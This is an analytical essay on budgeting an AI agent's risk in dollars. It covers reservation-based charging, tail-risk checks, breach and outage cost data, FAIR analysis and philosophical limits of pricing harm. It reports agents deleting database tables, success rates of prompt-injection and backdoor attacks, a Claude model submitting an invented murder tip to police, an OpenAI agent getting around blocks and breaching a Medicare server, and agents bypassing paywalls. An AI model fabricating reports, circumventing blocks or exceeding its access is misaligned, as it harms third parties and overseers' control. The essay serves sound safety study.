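| Reversible change | Correct an address | The software records the proposed change without making it |
| Destructive change | Permanently delete an account | The software logs the proposed deletion |
| Large payment | Refund an expensive order | The software drafts the refund for a person to approve |
| External commitment | Email a customer | The software passes the request to a person |

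The software assigns each action's class from the tool's specification, regardless of how the agent describes it. An action that fits several classes, such as a payment that also notifies a supplier, counts as an external commitment because the retailer can't undo the part that involves an outsider. The operator sets the threshold between small and large payments in advance, and it doesn't change with the remaining budget.

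The free classes let routine work continue, but they miss some risks. Many small payments can add up to a large one, so the software also has to total them. Reading customer records is free, even though disclosures often start with such a read. Chen's system keeps a separate budget for reads, but the paper leaves to future work how much a loss of privacy should count against a budget.

### How much budget agents needed in Chen's tests

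Chen tested the system in four environments and measured how large a budget the agent needed in each before the software allowed half of its chargeable actions, giving more weight to actions that involved more authority.

| Environment | Budget needed |
|---|---|
| Simulated customer-service refunds | 289 |
| Recorded runs of a retail agent | 576 |
| Recorded runs of an airline agent | 1,014 |
| Proposed changes to a database | 6,457 |

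Chen attributes the 22-fold range to how hard it is to reverse the worst actions in each environment. The cost of a refund is capped, an airline booking involves another party, and a deleted database table is gone unless someone has a backup. The exact figures depend on loss values that Chen chose, so the retailer couldn't use them unchanged, but they suggest that a budget suited to refunds would stop a database agent from doing almost anything.

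In the refund simulation, charging by risk did better than a simple limit on each action. The simple limit allowed 75% of the agent's authority, with an average loss of $287. A risk budget of 700 allowed 77%, with an average loss of $147. These losses include the cost of wrongly refusing customers. Without that cost, a system that blocked everything would have scored best. The simulation had only five scenarios, and Chen designed all of them.

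In the database results, a slight increase in the budget removed most of its protection. Chen collected 360 sequences of actions that three language models had proposed, and replayed them under different budgets. At a budget of 6,250, the software allowed no destructive actions and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, a destructive action went through in 53% of the sequences and the average loss rose to $947. The charge for deleting a table was about 6,400, so the larger budget was just enough for one deletion.

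Chen also ran the three models on a live test database. In all 30 runs with a budget of 500, the software prevented all the losses that occurred without it, but that budget was smaller than the charge for any harmful action. With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted an important table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. After a refusal under the smaller budget, the models proposed an average of 1 to 2.4 further chargeable actions, depending on the model and the task.

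### Why the charge has to come first

Khan collected 63 confirmed cases, dating from 2023 to 2026, from public reports on 21 software projects. In each, agents spent more on model calls than their users intended. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days. These are computing costs, but harm can be accounted for in the same way. Developers often fixed the faults within days, but Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented the overrun before a user paid for it. This is partly because people rarely report an overrun that didn't happen. Khan doesn't use the cases to estimate how common overruns are.

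Khan's experiments are better evidence. In them, some budget tools checked spending only after each call, so they let through one call that broke the limit, as the pause rule in *The Controllability Trap* does. A circuit breaker in Mohammadi's simulation had the same weakness. It halted the agents only after it detected too much loss, and when its information arrived late, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

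The alternative is to reserve the charge before the action runs. Khan's software sets aside an upper estimate of what a call will cost, refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, and returns the unused part afterwards. In 160 live tests, it never exceeded its cap or refused a call it should have allowed. Its standard estimates were typically four to six times the actual cost, which left much of the budget reserved but unused while each call was running.

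Reservations also prevent several agents from spending the same money. If two agents check a $500 balance at the same moment, each may decide it can afford a $400 refund. Khan reproduced this fault with agents running in parallel, and they exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. When the software let only one agent at a time check and update the balance, the agents stayed within the limit in every run.

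Sometimes the software can't tell whether an action happened, for example because the connection failed after it sent the request. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, returns the reserved budget only if it can confirm that the action never started. If the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement, it charges the maximum. The retailer's refund tool needs a similar rule, because a refund that seems to have failed may already have reached the customer.

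Returning unused reservations is harder to justify when the charge is for risk. Suppose the ledger reserves $100,000 for each email and returns it once the email turns out to be fine. The agent could then send hundreds of emails one after another, each with a 1% chance of disaster, and the budget wouldn't shrink until one went wrong. Chen's system doesn't return the difference between the charge and the actual loss, so the budget runs out sooner than the losses alone would require, but this limits the total risk.

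The agent shouldn't supply the estimates itself, even if it is honest. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five agents could predict, at each step of a task, how much more of their budget they would need. Agents that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at predicting (a correlation of about 0.35). Undercharging is also harder to notice than overcharging. In Mohammadi's simulation, charging half the correct amount caused the agents to exceed their risk limit without warning in 32% of runs, while charging four times the correct amount blocked nearly all their work, which an operator would soon notice.

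### Checking the worst outcomes at every step

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that measures risk in points and applies a version of expected shortfall to each step an agent takes. Fixed rules first score each tool call on its name and contents, with higher scores for actions that are irreversible, send data outside the company or involve personal information. A simple lookup scores 0.4, while an email to an outside address can score 39 or more. The system then combines this score with one from a language model and converts the result to the scale of the budget, which is 20 points for a whole task.

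Before each step, the system generates 200 versions of what the agent might produce and scores each one. It averages the worst 5%, giving the very worst the most weight, and compares this weighted average with the remaining budget. If the average is too high, the system rejects the step and has the agent try something else. After repeated failures, for example three, it ends the task with a safe standard reply. When a step goes ahead, the system deducts only the score of what the agent actually produced.

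Pan and colleagues tested the system with four language models and three kinds of attack. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker adds malicious instructions to the user's request. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. In a backdoor attack, a hidden trigger makes the agent follow a harmful plan.

| Attack | Success rate with no defence | Success rate with the system |
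|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor | 85.2% | 35.2% |

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, 63.6% compared with 61.8%. But between 30% and 45% of attacks still succeeded, so the system would need other defences.

When Pan and colleagues charged each action the average of all cases instead of the average of the worst cases, direct attacks succeeded 78.9% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. An ordinary average is always lower than an average of the worst cases, so the same 20-point budget became looser, and a tighter budget might have recovered some of the protection. But the agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, which a looser budget doesn't explain. Removing the shared budget weakened protection even more, and direct attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time.

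The system needs 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent, mostly because of the sampling. Pan and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 37% in one test. They report 43% for an agent with no defence, so the rate appears to count every ordinary task that the agent failed, not only harmless cases that the system wrongly flagged.

The 200 samples are versions of the agent's own output, so they can reveal a mistake only if the agent makes it in at least one of them and the scoring software detects it. If the agent attaches the wrong file 1% of the time, about two of the 200 sampled emails would carry it, and there is a 13% chance that none would. If the wrong file does appear, the software still has to detect that the spreadsheet of orders belongs to other customers.

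## Putting disclosure, outages and reputation into dollars

A budget in dollars needs a price for every harm that isn't already a sum of money. The charges for the retailer's mass email all depended on one assumption, that sending the wrong file would cost $500,000. Surveys, public loss records and insurance claims offer some evidence for such figures. They are fairly informative about data disclosure, less so about short outages, and provide almost no evidence about reputation.

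### Disclosed records

The best-known price for disclosed data is an average cost per record. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) puts it at $160 for a customer record containing personal information, $168 for an employee record and $178 for a record of intellectual property. The Ponemon Institute, which gathers the data for IBM, conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach in the year to February 2025. Interviewees marked each cost on a number line instead of giving an exact amount, and estimated indirect costs separately, so the figures are insiders' estimates and not audited accounts.

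The average breach in that survey cost $4.44 million. Of that, detection and investigation accounted for $1.47 million, lost business for $1.38 million, the later response (including lawyers, fines and help for victims) for $1.20 million, and notifying people for $0.39 million. The average has since risen to $4.99 million, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). In the United States it is $11.5 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

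The $160 average per record comes from the 2025 survey, which covered only breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, and IBM warns against applying it to breaches of millions. Many of the costs don't grow in proportion to the number of records. *Problems With Using Record Count as a Proxy for Risk*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and risk managers, gives the example of a $100,000 retainer for investigators, which adds $100 per record to a breach of 1,000 records and 10 cents per record to a breach of a million.

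A straight line with a fixed cost allows for this. ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach* gives one that researchers fitted to Ponemon's data for 2014:

cost = $2,862,000 + $103 × number of records.

The cost per record is then $389 for a breach of 10,000 records and $132 for one of 100,000. But the line explains only 24% of the variation in cost, and it fails for small breaches. If the retailer's agent pastes one customer's order history into a reply to another customer, the estimated cost is $2.9 million by the line and $160 by the flat rate, but neither figure is based on data from breaches that small.

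Public records cover a wider range of sizes than Ponemon's survey. The Cyentia Institute, a firm that analyses security data, collected 1,893 incidents with known losses for its *IRIS 2022*. A quarter of the incidents in its per-record analysis cost less than $8 per record, and a quarter cost more than $4,376. Only 7% of the losses fell within the survey's range. Even inside that range, Cyentia's *Exaggeration per record* estimates that a flat rate per record has about a 74% chance of missing by 100% or more and about a 37% chance of missing by a factor of ten.

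The Cyentia Institute proposes replacing the single price with a set of probabilities:

| Records affected | Flat rate of $160 | Chance of losing at least $100,000 | At least $1 million | At least $10 million | At least $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1.6 million | 69.2% | 35.6% | 10.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 million | $160 million | 84.8% | 56.2% | 23.8% | 5.7% |
| 100 million | $16 billion | 94.0% | 75.2% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

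The flat rate gives a loss of $16 billion for the largest breach in the table, but the chance of losing $1 billion or more is only 2.7%.

These probabilities closely follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. A few enormous losses pull the mean far above the median. For 10,000 records, the median is about $380,000 and the mean about $12 million. Expected loss uses the mean, so with a 1% chance of attaching the wrong file, each email would use about $120,000 of the agent's budget. Mistakenly using the median would reduce the charge to $3,800. The mean is hard to trust, though, because it depends on losses that would bankrupt a small retailer many times over. Such a retailer could sensibly cap the loss at what it has to lose, but customers may bear some of the harm above the cap.

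The type of incident matters as well as its size. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) puts the median loss across all incidents from 2015 to 2024 at $603,000. For accidental disclosures and misuse by insiders, the median had trended down to $6,900 by 2024, with one in ten costing more than $1.6 million. An agent that emails the wrong file is more like a careless employee than a ransomware gang, so these figures are probably the better guide. They still leave out much of the indirect damage, because losses reach public records mainly through lawsuits, company filings and other easily counted costs.

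Insurance claims are the strongest evidence, since insurers have to pay the amounts or set money aside for them. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) draws on about 38,000 American claims with recorded losses, for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Half of the losses exceeded $83,000, a tenth exceeded $920,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $5 million. IBM's average is more than 50 times Verizon's median, mostly because Verizon's claims include small incidents, fraud and ransomware, while IBM averages over sizeable data breaches. Verizon also calculated an average but left it out of the study to stop it from circulating on its own.

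The claims data is also incomplete, because the study omits any incident that cost no more than the policy's deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. Most of an agent's small disclosures would cost less than that, so the retailer would have to estimate their cost from the staff time it spends on each one.

### Minutes of outage

For a shop, most of the cost of a short outage is profit on sales that never happen:

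lost profit = minutes × sales per minute × profit margin × share of sales lost for good.

Suppose the retailer sells $50 million of goods a year, or $95 a minute, and keeps 40% after paying for the goods. A twelve-minute outage at an average hour interrupts $1,140 of sales. Even if none of those customers came back to complete their purchases, the retailer would lose only $456 of profit.

Published averages give a very different figure. Splunk's *Beyond the $600 Billion Cost of Downtime* (2026) reports that downtime costs more than $900,000 an hour, or $15,000 a minute. At that rate, the same outage would cost $180,000. Splunk sells monitoring software. Its figure includes fines and ransoms and comes from a survey of 2,000 executives at the world's largest companies, so a smaller retailer can't use it to price its own outages.

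The cost of an outage depends heavily on when it happens. Zala (2026), in *How Online Retailers Can Keep Systems Running Through Peak Season Traffic*, contrasts a slow checkout on a quiet Tuesday, which loses a few orders, with the same fault on Black Friday morning. He cites Adobe's forecast that Americans will spend $275.1 billion online in November and December 2026, including $15.1 billion on Cyber Monday. That would be more than three times the season's daily average, and the season is itself busier than the rest of the year.

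The cost per minute also depends on how long an outage lasts. Customers who see an error often wait or try again. In a survey of 2,000 Australians by the payments company FreedomPay, shoppers abandoned a purchase after 10 to 11 minutes of payment trouble, according to Dynamic Business' *Payment outages put up to AU$3.1 billion of sales at risk*. A two-minute outage may therefore cost the retailer almost nothing, while an hour-long one loses many of the sales it interrupts. Most outages are short. *Oh Dear report says most website outages are brief* (Salivio, 2026) gives a median length of 1.9 minutes and a mean of 21.9 across 1.8 million website outages. A cost per minute taken from the long outages would overcharge an agent for a typical one.

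Recovery and service credits add costs that rise in jumps. Engineers may need an hour to check the orders that failed halfway, whether the outage lasted three minutes or thirty. Service credits are refunds that a provider owes its business customers when availability falls below a promised level. If that level is 99.9% a month, the first 43 minutes of outage trigger no credits, but the next minute can trigger a refund to every customer. Shoppers have no such contract, but a retailer that runs a marketplace might have one with its sellers.

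The broader surveys mostly cover serious outages. The Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) reports that 57% of respondents put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and one in five put the cost of their latest impactful outage above $1 million. In Verizon's claims, business interruption had a median cost of about $90,000, and the median for retailers was 65% higher. These figures can help to price an outage of a day but not one of minutes, because companies don't file claims for something as brief as a twelve-minute restart.

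The retailer can usually estimate the cost of an outage from its own data. Its order records show sales for every hour of the year, and after an outage it can check how many interrupted customers came back to buy. The software could then look up the cost of an outage in the current hour before the agent restarts anything. This conversion relies more on the operator's own measurements than any other in this section.

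### Reputation

For companies with traded shares, economists estimate reputational damage with an event study. They first predict how the share price would have moved without the bad news, usually from the movement of the whole market that day. The gap between the prediction and the actual price, multiplied by the number of shares, is the loss of market value. They then subtract the direct cost:

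reputational loss = unexplained fall in market value − direct loss.

Suppose a company worth $2 billion announces a data leak on a day when the market doesn't move, and its shares fall 3%. Shareholders have lost $60 million. If investors expect fines, repairs and compensation to cost $20 million, the other $40 million counts as reputational loss.

Reputational losses depend heavily on what went wrong. *Measuring Reputational Risk* (Perry and de Fontnouvelle, 2005) studied announcements of large operational losses. Market value fell by about the amount of the loss when an outside event had caused it, which implies no reputational damage, but by more than twice the loss when the cause was internal fraud. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied British firms that regulators had punished. Reputational losses were nearly nine times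 the fines when a firm had harmed its customers or investors, but there were no such losses when the victims were third parties. For cyber incidents, the Cyentia Institute describes the evidence of lasting reputational damage as mixed.

"Nine times the fine" would be a poor rule for agents, because neither study covers an agent's blunder, which is neither an outside event nor fraud. The reputation figure is also calculated by subtraction, so it includes everything the direct estimate missed, such as future lawsuits and investors' new doubts about the management.

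The method can't detect small losses either. If the $2 billion company's shares move by 1.5% on an ordinary day, its value changes by $30 million, so the effect of a $50,000 embarrassment wouldn't be noticeable. Nor does the method work for a private retailer, a city council or a person whom an agent has falsely accused of fraud, because none of them has a share price. Even for a listed company, it measures only what shareholders lost, which may be very little if the company treats customers badly but they have nowhere else to go.

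A private retailer could instead count the customers who leave. After a disclosure, it could compare how often affected customers reorder with how often similar unaffected customers do, and multiply the shortfall by the profit each customer brings. That would take months and could only start after an incident, so the retailer has to guess until it has the results.

The retailer should also avoid counting reputation twice. IBM includes reputational damage and lost customers in "lost business", which makes up 31% of the average breach's cost, so its figure of $160 a record already covers some of the damage to reputation. Verizon's claims exclude reputational damage, so the retailer would have to add it to an estimate based on them.

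### Converting one incident with FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a widely used method for combining such pieces. It defines risk as how often a loss is likely to happen and how large it is likely to be, and analysts estimate each as a range. They divide the size of a loss into primary losses, which fall on the organisation directly, and secondary losses, which arise when customers, regulators or courts react. The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, rejects flat per-record prices in *Drawing FAIR™ Conclusions from Cyentia's Information Risk Insights Study (IRIS)*.

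FAIR sorts losses into six forms. Productivity covers work and sales that stop. Response covers the cost of managing the incident, and replacement covers the cost of replacing assets. Fines and judgments come from regulators and courts. Competitive advantage covers losses from secrets that help a rival, and reputation covers business lost because people think less of the organisation.

Suppose the retailer's agent emails 5,000 customers and attaches a file with the names, addresses and orders of 10,000 others. Staff take the shop offline for an hour to make sure that nothing else is leaking. The loss might break down like this:

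| Form of loss | Low | Most likely | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | $200 | $1,100 | $18,000 | Sales records, with a guess at how many sales are lost for good |
| Response | $5,000 | $25,000 | $480,000 | Insurance claims, with a guess at the low figure |
| Replacement | $0 | $0 | $0 | The agent copied the file and destroyed nothing |
| Fines and judgments | $0 | $0 | $4,100,000 | Insurance claims |
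| Competitive advantage | $0 | $0 | $0 | Judgment that the orders are of little use to a rival |
| Reputation | $0 | $10,000 | $100,000 | Guess |
| Total | $5,200 | $36,100 | about $4.7 million | |

The productivity figures come from the outage formula. The low figure assumes an hour with a quarter of average sales, 30% of them lost for good. The most likely figure assumes average sales and 50% lost, and the high figure assumes ten times average sales and 80% lost.

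Verizon gives a median cost of about $25,000 for incident response and about $480,000 at the higher end. Lawsuits and fines exceeded $4.1 million in the worst cases, but only 6.4% of all claims involved any such liability. Retailers had the highest rate, at about 18%, so even for them the most likely liability cost is zero. The true rates may be higher because lawsuits can be filed years later.

The reputation row assumes that each affected customer would have brought in $100 of future profit. It also assumes that between 0% and 10% of these customers leave, most likely 1%, though no study supports those percentages.

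The high total assumes that everything goes badly at once. FAIR analysts usually avoid that assumption by running a simulation, which draws a value from each range and adds them up, thousands of times, to show how often the total exceeds any given amount. Without a lawsuit or fine, the worst total in the table is about $600,000. The assumed loss of $500,000 is therefore possible but pessimistic, at about 14 times the most likely figure.

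Other methods give different estimates for the same file. The flat rate gives a loss of $1.6 million, and the straight line from 2014 gives $3.9 million. Cyentia's probabilities for 10,000 records give a median loss of about $380,000, but its median for accidental disclosures is $6,900. The wide range in the table reflects what is known better than any single one of these figures.

Some of its rows are also more reliable than others. The retailer can measure lost sales itself. Estimates of response costs draw on thousands of claims, though most of those followed attacks, not misdirected emails. Claims show that legal costs are rare and occasionally enormous, but they can't be used to predict which incident will end in court. The reputation figures are only guesses, even when written in dollars.

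### A monthly budget in dollars

The simplest way to turn such estimates into a budget is to add up expected losses. *Delegation Risk in 5 Minutes*, a guide to a framework for splitting an agent's work among limited components, calls the total "delegation risk".

The guide's example is a program that answers employees' questions in Slack. The component that searches documents has a risk of $5 a month, the language model that writes answers $50, and the component that posts them $1. The total of $56 is well below the budget of $500, so the design is acceptable under the guide. When a total exceeds the budget, the designer adds safeguards.

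The total is easy to explain to a manager, and its breakdown shows where the risk lies, here almost entirely in the language model. But the guide doesn't derive the $50 from a probability and a damage figure, even though the approval depends on it. The retailer would face the same difficulty. If its agent sends four mass emails a month, each with a 1% chance of carrying the wrong file, the most likely loss of $36,100 gives a risk of $1,444 a month. The low figure gives $208, which fits a $500 budget, and the high one gives $188,000, which exceeds it hundreds of times over.

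### Pricing an agent's actions from its trace

A more detailed method prices what the agent actually does. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose "trace-economic underwriting" for insurers. A trace is the record of an agent's tool calls during a task. Fixed rules score every action in it on five features:

- irreversibility, from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion
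- blast radius, or how many files, records or people the action affects
- uncertainty about whether the action is right
- timing, or how early in the task it comes
- attribution, or how well the logs could prove that the agent caused a loss

The score for an action is

irreversibility × (weighted sum of the other four).

An action that changes nothing therefore scores zero, however uncertain it is. Irreversibility is 0.80 for sending an email, 0.90 for a completed payment, and 0.20 for adding a database entry that someone can roll back.

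The score for the whole task, R, gives 60% of the weight to the average action and 40% to the average of the worst fifth, so that one dangerous step doesn't disappear among many harmless ones. A standard S-shaped curve converts R into a probability of loss:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6R)).

With R at zero the probability is 4.7%, and with R at 0.5 it is 50%. The numbers 3 and 6 are defaults that need recalibrating for each field of work. In customer service the relationship can reverse, because an agent may fail by doing too little when a policy blocks it.

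The expected loss is the probability of a loss times its severity, the size of the loss if one occurs. Severity depends on the value of what the customer has exposed to the agent. Deductibles, policy limits and doubts about attribution reduce the expected loss to the amount an insurer would expect to pay.

Xu and colleagues work through an example in which a coding agent fixes a date-reading bug and then runs a migration, a program that rewrites records in a live database. The agent's first six actions only read files and score zero. Editing the code raises the probability of loss from 4.7% to 5.9%, and it reaches 22.1% by the end of the task, after the migration. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is then $6,453. A rule that stops highly irreversible actions once the probability passes 15% would have blocked the migration.

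In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, charging all customers of an agent product the same premium missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700. Trace pricing reduced the error to $569. Much of that improvement comes from the simulation's design, because Xu and colleagues first chose each task's true probability of failure, then generated every feature except timing from it, with some random noise. The method recovered a pattern they had built in, and real traces may not contain one as clear.

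The score did less well on real traces from 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents, where it separated risky runs from safe ones only modestly, with an AUC of 0.637. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen risky run above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. A neural network trained on the same runs reached 0.676, but Xu and colleagues prefer their score because a customer or claims adjuster can check it.

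Xu and colleagues also had an expert review the labels for 300 traces, and the expert accepted 295 unchanged. The labels were already filled in, which makes agreement easier. More importantly, they acknowledge that the review supports the labels but not the size of the losses. They set the dollar scale from 31 public cases and from assumed customer profiles, such as $12,000 of exposed assets for a support team and $250,000 for a finance team. If the resulting loss estimates are ten times too low, the prices are also ten times too low.

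A retailer would also have to change the method before using it for a consequence budget. In customer support, attribution has the largest of the four weights, at 0.40. That makes sense for an insurer, which pays only for losses that someone can prove. A budget should also count harm that is hard to trace, because otherwise the agent's least traceable mistakes would use up the least of it.

The method calls in a person when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of the review, and this rule needs less precision than any other part of the method. Xu and colleagues assume that a review costs $45 in customer support. If the wrong file has a 1% chance of going out and a reviewer would always catch it, checking the mass email is worth the cost whenever the mistake would cost more than $4,500. The lowest total in the FAIR table is $5,200, so the retailer has enough information to have someone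 open the attachment first, even though it can't say whether the mistake would cost $5,000 or $4 million.

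## What a dollar limit leaves out

The loss estimates for the retailer's misdirected file cover only the retailer's own losses. They include harm to the customers whose addresses went to strangers only as possible lawsuits and lost sales. Two incidents that became public in autumn 2026 show how little a company can lose when its agent harms outsiders.

### A false murder tip and a breached government portal

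Anthropic disclosed the first incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

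The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police objected in a statement that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact.

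The second incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that websites repeatedly blocked the agent and it found a way around the blocks (*Press conference*, 2026). According to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent found that it could make the Medicare statistics server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information or deleted anything, and Albanese said there was no evidence of harm to any individual.

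OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. It emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public, and staff found the message the next day. The agency's security team then spent several days, and at least one night, confirming the flaw. A forensic investigation and a government taskforce followed.

A dollar limit would probably have stopped neither agent. Neither a police tip nor a request to a statistics website has a dollar amount attached. The operators lost nothing at the time, so a ledger of actual losses would have stayed at zero. A ledger of expected losses could have included the cost of an investigation or a fine, but only if someone had foreseen those costs and estimated how likely they were. Anthropic's report also describes cases where Claude got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. If a website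 charges $20 for a dataset and an agent gets it without paying, the operator's accounts show a $20 saving.

The charge is for the risk, so a charge near zero was too low even though little harm followed. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person or given a family false hope, and the agent did nothing to prevent either outcome.

### Losses that fall on other people

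Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. Arthur Pigou's standard remedy, from *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), is a tax equal to the damage done to others, so that whoever causes the damage takes it into account. A consequence budget can do the same thing without collecting any tax:

charge = operator's expected loss + everyone else's expected loss.

Suppose the Medicare breach cost the Australian government 100 days of staff time at $600 a day, or $60,000. If one research task in a thousand ended in a similar breach, each task would carry an extra charge of $60. A dollar budget can therefore include third-party losses, and leaving them out is the operator's choice.

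Losses to people other than the user are easy to leave out by accident. The Australian government's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency (ASD, 2026) relays a news report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The user got what they wanted, so counting only the user's losses would miss the harm to the other customer. Similarly, Mohammadi's charge for a purchase leaves out whatever the buyer can recover, but some of that money may come from a supplier who has already made the goods.

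Finding out what other people lost is harder. The retailer can read its own sales records, but a victim may not know that an agent was involved, or whose it was. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the security researcher Ax Sharma says companies should assume they can't see such behaviour either, unless they monitor their agents as they run.

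Mohammadi's rule for actions that the software can't identify is to charge them at the highest rate among the classes they might belong to. Submitting an unfamiliar form on an unfamiliar website would then use a lot of the budget. The rule might have caught the false tip, but it would also have held up much of a test that consisted of trying things on random web pages. It would have helped less against the Medicare agent, whose instructions went through a page that anyone may query.

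### Whose money measures the harm

Economists usually price a harm to someone else by asking what that person would pay to avoid it (willingness to pay) or what they would demand to put up with it (willingness to accept). The two amounts can differ widely.

Willingness to pay depends on wealth. A customer with $200 to spare can't offer more than $200 to keep her home address private, while a rich customer might offer $5,000. A ledger based on those offers would charge the agent 25 times as much for exposing the rich customer's address, so an agent trying to save its budget would shift risks to poorer people.

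Willingness to accept has no such ceiling, and it is usually higher. Horowitz and McConnell (2002), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, found that people on average demanded about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The ratio was about three for ordinary goods and about ten for public goods and other goods that people don't normally buy. Part of the gap may come from how experimenters ask the question. But choosing between the measures also means deciding who starts with the right. The gym customer already had a place on the waiting list, so the natural measure is what she would have accepted to give it up, rather than what she would have paid to keep someone else's agent from interfering.

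Governments have a partial answer to the problem of wealth. Many use a value of statistical life, which is the total that a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's figure is $13.2 million in 2023 prices. That is what you get if 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying:

$132 ÷ (1/100,000) = $13.2 million.

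The department bases its figure on what people pay, but deliberately uses the same figure for everyone, whatever their age or income. An operator could likewise charge an agent's budget the same amount for any customer's address.

Despite its name, the figure is only a value for slight risks spread over many people. Nobody intends it as the price at which a particular person may be killed. It rests on decades of research, mostly into how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. No comparable research exists for a false lead in a murder case, so an operator that wanted to add that harm to its ledger would have to make up a number.

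### Losses that money can't make good

If the retailer's agent overcharges a customer by $38, a refund puts her back where she was. If the agent deletes the only copy of her wedding photographs, the retailer might pay for a holiday as compensation, and she might even agree that she is no worse off overall, but she still won't have the photographs.

In *Theories of Compensation* (1989), Robert Goodin distinguishes compensation that gives people other means to the same ends, as the $38 does, from compensation that helps them pursue different ends, as the holiday does. He thinks the second kind is worse even when it leaves people equally satisfied, because it disrupts the lives they had chosen. Adding up satisfaction in dollars leaves out that disruption.

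An economist can reply that the purpose of a charge is to determine whether an action goes ahead, not to compensate for the loss. Courts award money for wrongful deaths without supposing that the money makes up for them. If losing the photographs is very bad, the operator can set a very high charge.

I think this reply succeeds as far as it goes, but it doesn't explain why the operator is entitled to spend the budget on that loss at all. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish two ways the law protects what someone has. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it if they pay a price set by a court. Under a property rule, they need the owner's consent first. A dollar budget treats everything an agent can reach as if a liability rule covered it, except that the owner isn't paid, because the charge is only an entry in the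 operator's ledger. Raising the price doesn't add a requirement for consent, so an agent with enough budget left could still delete the photographs without asking.

### Values with no common measure

The objections so far have been that the operator is unlikely to find the right number. Some philosophers doubt that a right number exists.

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz (1986) calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. His example is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a legal career with slightly more pay would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the original careers weren't equally good.

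If a twelve-minute outage and a leaked order history have the same dollar charge, a thirteen-minute outage must have a higher charge than the leak. A single dollar scale therefore can't represent the view that neither harm is worse than the other, even with the extra minute.

The person may simply not know which career is better, since someone who is unsure would also say that a small raise doesn't settle it. John Broome suggests another explanation in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). "Better than" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that cases in the middle have no definite answer. Under either explanation, the retailer has much the same problem, because it has to write down an exact number when its judgment supports only a range.

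Raz also makes a stronger claim about particular goods, such as companionship. He argues that refusing to treat companionship as something to exchange for money is part of being a companion. Many people will take a job that keeps them away from their spouse for a month, but would be indignant if someone offered them the same money just to stay away. On Raz's view, people who refuse the offer aren't putting any price on the month, even a very high one, and they would be worse friends or spouses if they did.

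Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) starts from the different ways people value things. They use some things, and they respect, love or admire others. A commodity is something to use, and its owner can sensibly swap it for anything of the same price. A person calls for respect, which limits what others may do to her, whatever they would gain. Anderson's objection to pricing therefore applies however high the price is, because a price expresses the attitude that suits a commodity.

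Anderson applies this to the wage studies behind the value of a statistical life. Workers may take a dangerous job because their families depend on them and they have few alternatives. Their choice shows how seriously they take their responsibilities, and it would be odd to read it as the value they put on their own lives. People also care whether they consented to a risk and had any say over it, and a figure per death leaves this out. Anderson would prefer citizens to settle safety standards by public argument.

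Her account explains the Philadelphia police's complaint better than a damage estimate does. Nobody acted on the tip, and the department presumably lost only a few hours of staff time. The police were offended that software had treated a murder investigation as something to practise on.

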